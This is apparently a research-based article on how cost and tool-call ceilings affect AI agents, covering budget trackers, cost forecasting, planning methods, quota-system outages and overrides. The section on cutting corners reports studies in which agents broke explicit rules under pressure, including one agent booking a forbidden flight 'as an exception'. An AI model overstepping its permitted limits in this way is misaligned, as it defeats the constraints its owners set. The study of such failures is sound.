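They tested it with three models on three sets of difficult search questions, allowing 100 uses of each tool. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The gains are small, and some are within the variation between repeated runs, but all nine are unlikely to be positive by chance.

The ceiling stopped very little work in that test. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question on the largest set and never reached 100. The problem was that agents gave up early, and the tracker probably helped by showing them how much they had left.

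A later test of Gemini 3 Flash on 500 real software faults is more relevant to false stops because its limits were tight.

| Limit on tool calls | Faults fixed without the tracker | With the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At the 50-call limit, both versions used about 46 calls and cost just under 19 cents per task. The tracker was therefore worth slightly more than ten extra calls, at almost no cost. But this test doesn't show whether the agent benefited from the count, the advice or simply some extra text.

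Nabi and colleagues designed an experiment in November 2026 to separate these effects. A small open model, Qwen3 Coder, repaired 136 short Python programs four times under each of five conditions. The ceiling was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In one condition, the prompt contained an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
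|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Ceiling enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Ceiling enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Ceiling enforced, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the ceiling lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Stating the budget recovered 4.4 of those points, while an unrelated sentence recovered 7.2. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out stating the budget being more than about one point better than the unrelated sentence. A running count of the remaining tokens did no better than an unrelated line shown at every turn, and three other wordings didn't help either.

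The size of the ceiling mattered much more. On a smaller set of programs, success rose from 63% when the ceiling allowed one attempt to 71% when it allowed two and 82% when it allowed four. A higher ceiling would also have kept most of the savings, since four attempts take only about 3,000 tokens. Without an announced ceiling, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs probably used more than nine-tenths of all the tokens.

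Differences in the tasks and budgets can reconcile the two studies. In the software test, an agent has to explore a large program, make its changes and then submit them. If it isn't told about the limit, the host may stop it before it submits anything. Nabi and colleagues' agent produced a complete program at every turn, and the host tested each one immediately, so a cutoff wouldn't leave finished work unsubmitted. Their budget was also in tokens, which are harder for a model to track than calls. An owner with long tasks should probably show the agent its remaining calls and tell it when to start finishing, but shouldn't expect a token figure alone to help much.

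A stated budget also can't replace an enforced one. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents a fixed budget for tools with different prices and told them after every call how much they had spent. GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 12.4%. Without any cost information, the rates were 65.5% and 75.3%.

### Whether agents can forecast their own costs

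A ceiling could stop fewer good runs if the agent could warn its owner that it would need more money, or that the task was hopeless. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models can do this. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. They worked in four environments:

- **Sokoban**, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
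- **Search-R1**, questions that need several searches, with 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench**, faults in real software, with up to 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, a simulated business that an agent runs for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space.

The researchers first recorded each agent working without an enforced budget. They then replayed the recording to the same model, one turn at a time. At each turn except the last, the model had to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible within the budget. For runs that succeeded, a range earned points only if it contained the true cost:

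**score = 1 − width of the range / true remaining cost**

The lowest possible score is zero. If the task will actually use 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it in all four environments. The ranges they predicted contained the true cost at most about half the time, and usually much less often. Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at forecasting. Opus succeeded most often on the search questions (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

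The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, ending a run the first time the model generated a statement that the task was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs across the five models, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

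| Model | Failed runs it stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per forecast in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

These savings seem too large for warnings that come so late. They are probably this large because a total in tokens gives long runs more weight, and the rule saved most on SWE-bench and Warehouse and almost nothing on the short search tasks. The Warehouse result is also less natural than the others, because the researchers chose targets and budgets that made half the cases impossible.

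The false-alarm rates apply to each forecast, and a long run has many forecasts. If a 2.2% chance of a false alarm applied independently at each of 20 turns, the rule would stop 36% of the good runs. The much smaller loss in the experiment suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 40% of runs fail at a cost of $1 each, and the rule halves that cost. It saves an average of $0.20 per run. If it also lowers the success rate by three percentage points, it saves about $6.67 for each success it loses. An owner who values a finished task at more than that should have the host pause and ask a person instead of ending the run. Each forecast also costs money because the host resends the history, so a check every five turns may be enough.

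Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 25.5% to about 90% on the simplest kind of forecast, whether a Sokoban run would succeed. The cost ranges it predicted contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. But models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so an owner would probably have to train a model on their own kind of work.

Sometimes the host can tell, without a forecast, that a task can't be finished within the limit. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), the minimum number of calls for each task is known, and the host ends a run as soon as too few calls remain. If a task needs three more calls and only two are left, the run would fail anyway, so stopping it early doesn't lose a success. Few real tasks have a known minimum, but some do, such as a form with five required lookups.

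### Planning within a hard budget

Liu, Tian and colleagues also compared several ways of planning within a budget that the software enforces. They gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools that cost between 5 and 50 units per call, so one bad choice could use up the whole budget.

Their own method, INTENT, works like this:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A separate model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call gives the agent what it needs.
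3. The software estimates the chance that each call will really do so, and divides its price by that chance to allow for retries.
4. If the total fits within the budget, the call goes ahead. If it doesn't, the agent sees the simulated plan and has to find a cheaper one.

Suppose a plan has a 10-unit call with a 50% chance of success and a 15-unit call with a 75% chance. The expected cost is 10/0.5 + 15/0.75 = 40 units, so the host allows the first call. If the first call cost 20 units, the total would be 60, and the host would refuse it even though the two prices add up to only 35. (An owner can make the rule stricter or looser by multiplying the total by a chosen factor.)

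The table compares the methods, counting any task that went over budget as a failure. The last two columns show token use as a multiple of that of an agent without cost information.

| Method | Success, GPT-4.1 mini | Success, GPT-5 nano | Tokens, GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told prices and spending, nothing enforced | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DFSDT: backs out of plans that would exceed the budget | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
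| BTP: fixes a quota of calls for each tool in advance | 46.4% | 57.7% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BATS: adapts its planning and checking to the remaining budget | 53.0% | 52.8% | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| One simulation of the rest of the task | 58.9% | 71.4% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.7 | 2.4 |

INTENT completed the most tasks, but the budget covered only tool charges. An agent whose main expense is tokens could lose more on the extra planning than it saves on tools. The prices were also random, whereas a real owner would hope that more expensive data is better. BTP looks like a reasonable choice for someone who wants most of the benefit without paying for extra tokens.

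BATS, from the researchers who built Budget Tracker, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult search questions from 12.6% to 24.6% in their own tests. But the cost rose from about 10 cents a question to $1.10, because BATS keeps starting new attempts until it has used its allowance. An agent that works this way will normally spend up to its ceiling, even when the ceiling is generous.

Li and colleagues take another approach, in which the agent explores several lines of enquiry and scores the progress of each. The software then chooses which one to continue:

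**chance of choosing a line ∝ score^(1 / share of budget left)**

Suppose two lines score 8 and 4. With the full budget left, the software picks the higher-scoring one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, it raises both scores to the fourth power and picks the higher-scoring one 94% of the time. On four sets of questions, a small open model answered 33.8% correctly with five tool calls, while the usual method of running several attempts and taking a vote reached 33.4% with 20 calls. The budget counted tool calls and output tokens but not input tokens, so the comparison could understate the cost of the scoring.

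### Whether a shortage makes agents cut corners

An agent short of money might skip a test or choose a supplier that its owner hasn't approved. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) list one cause of such behaviour as a step budget too short for the required checks. They gave agents tasks with strict rules that conflicted with the goal. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After several searches, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception".

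GPT-4o passed 71.1% of the rule checks under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.2% to 46.8%. GPT-4o achieved its goal 60.9% of the time under low pressure and 69.0% under high pressure, counting successes in which it broke a rule. Repeating the rules prominently in the prompt didn't reduce the decline in GPT-4o's pass rate. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that plans reduced Gemini's decline from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

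This is weak evidence about ceilings because the models are old and the experiment combined urgency with tasks that were sometimes impossible. In the Tokyo example, the agent refused to break the rule when nobody stressed the urgency.

Other studies are relevant but don't isolate the budget either. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that eight models broke rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of economic tasks, so some rule-breaking is common, but this doesn't show that tight budgets cause it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that weigh choosing a certified supplier against saving the company money. A tight budget could plausibly do harm this way, particularly if the prompt stresses saving. A proper test would give agents the same rules and the same achievable task, change only the budget, and count the violations.

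An owner can pay for important checks separately. If a coding task has a $2 budget, the host could keep $0.30 of it to run the tests itself after the agent finishes, so the agent can't save money by skipping them. For purchases, the payment software can reject uncertified suppliers whatever the price.

### When the quota system itself fails

Enforcing a ceiling requires software that counts spending or usage and blocks requests over the limit, and that software can fail for everyone at once. On 14 December 2020, Google services that require people to sign in, including Gmail and YouTube, failed around the world for about 47 minutes. Google's incident report traces the failure to the automatic system that sets quotas for Google's own services.

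In October, Google had started moving the service that verifies users' identities to a new quota system. Parts of the old system remained and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period ended, the automation cut the service's quota to match, and the service's database could no longer save new data. For security reasons, the service doesn't use outdated records, so it soon began rejecting sign-ins. Google had safety checks against mistaken quota changes, but they didn't cover cases where the reported usage of a single service was zero. Engineers ended the outage by turning off quota enforcement.

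The outage on 12 June 2025 had a different cause, a fault in code for extra quota checks. Google Cloud checks requests with a program called Service Control, which decides whether each one is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's report on that incident, engineers had added the code to Service Control on 29 May. They released it region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, so nobody noticed it. On 12 June, a new policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and kept crashing each time it restarted.

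Google finished rolling out a bypass for the faulty code within about 40 minutes. Recovery in one of its largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once, without the random waits between retries that prevent such a surge. Google said it would change the program so that a failed check lets requests through.

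The affected customers had not used too much in either case. A faulty gateway could cause the same kind of outage at a smaller organisation. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 runs a day, a 47-minute failure would block about 326 runs. At $5 per false stop, that would cost about $1,630, the same as three days of ordinary false stops under the $2 ceiling.

The reports suggest some simple precautions. Software shouldn't cut a busy service's quota to almost nothing because of one reading, and a person should confirm any very large reduction. New limits, including changes to settings, should go to one gateway first, since a setting triggered the 2025 crash. Counting refusals across all agents also helps. If five agents in a thousand reach their ceilings in the same minute, they have probably overspent, but if 900 do, the ceiling is probably broken. Someone should then be able to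 switch it off quickly while a simpler limit at the provider stays in force.

### Sharing a limit fairly

A shared limit can stop an agent that has used very little. Suppose four teams share 40,000 input tokens a minute but together want 80,000. If the gateway serves requests as they arrive, each team gets about half of what it asks for, so the team that asks for the most gets the largest share. Max-min fairness instead starts with equal shares, then divides whatever a team doesn't need among the others.

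| Team | Wants | Served as requests arrive | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| D | 50,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |

The two small teams can now finish their work, and a runaway agent in team D can't slow them down. But the gateway has to divide shares by team. If it divides them by agent and team D splits its work among five agents, team D gets about 25,700 tokens and team C only about 5,100.

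Equal shares also ignore how much the work matters. Once an agent reaches its ceiling, the system blocks an urgent repair just as it would a weekly summary. Models don't seem to be good at rationing their own usage. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and a calculator. When calls were limited, the models often used them on questions where a tool helped little, and frequently exceeded explicit budgets.

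Wu and colleagues then trained a small program to predict from a model's internal state which questions it couldn't answer without searching, and gave search calls to those questions first. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma 3's score on one task from 0.67 to 0.71. The method didn't help every model, and it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't usually offer. Refusing a call can also sometimes prevent a worse answer. When GPT-OSS-120B already had a good answer, searching made the answer worse in 48 of 150 cases.

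Most owners would find it simpler to hold back part of the budget. A company with a daily ceiling of $150 could stop ordinary work at $120 and keep $30 for urgent tasks. At $0.50 a run, that pays for 60 urgent runs. On a busy day without any emergencies, the company would refuse up to 60 ordinary runs for no benefit. If the ordinary work can wait, releasing the reserve an hour before the budget resets would let some of those runs go ahead.

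### Priorities, exceptions and overrides

Any exemption that lets important work exceed a ceiling can also be used for work that only looks important. As with budget labels, the person or system that created the task should set its urgency, and the agent shouldn't be able to. People will still tend to mark their own work as urgent, so each team needs a limit on urgent runs, such as ten a day, to make it think about which ones it needs.

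An exception for a busy period, such as the earnings season in Snowflake's procedure, needs an end date as well as an upper limit, because people may forget to remove it.

A human override handles cases that nobody predicted, but it raises the most the owner could lose. Suppose five managers can each add $100 to the $150 daily ceiling, up to twice a day. The real ceiling is then $1,150. That may be acceptable, as long as the owner plans for that figure rather than $150.

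The manager also needs better evidence than the agent's own request. Since the models in *BAGEN* consistently underestimated their remaining costs, an agent that asks for another $2 to finish will often need more. The host should show what the run has spent, which milestones it has verified, and what similar tasks have cost. If a manager gets dozens of these requests a day, the ceiling is probably too low, and the manager will start approving requests without reading them.

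If nobody is available to ask at night, the host could extend a run's ceiling once, by 20%, provided the run has passed a verified milestone. On the service with 10,000 runs a day and a $2 ceiling per run, these extensions could add up to $4,000 a day, so the service's total daily ceiling should stay the same.
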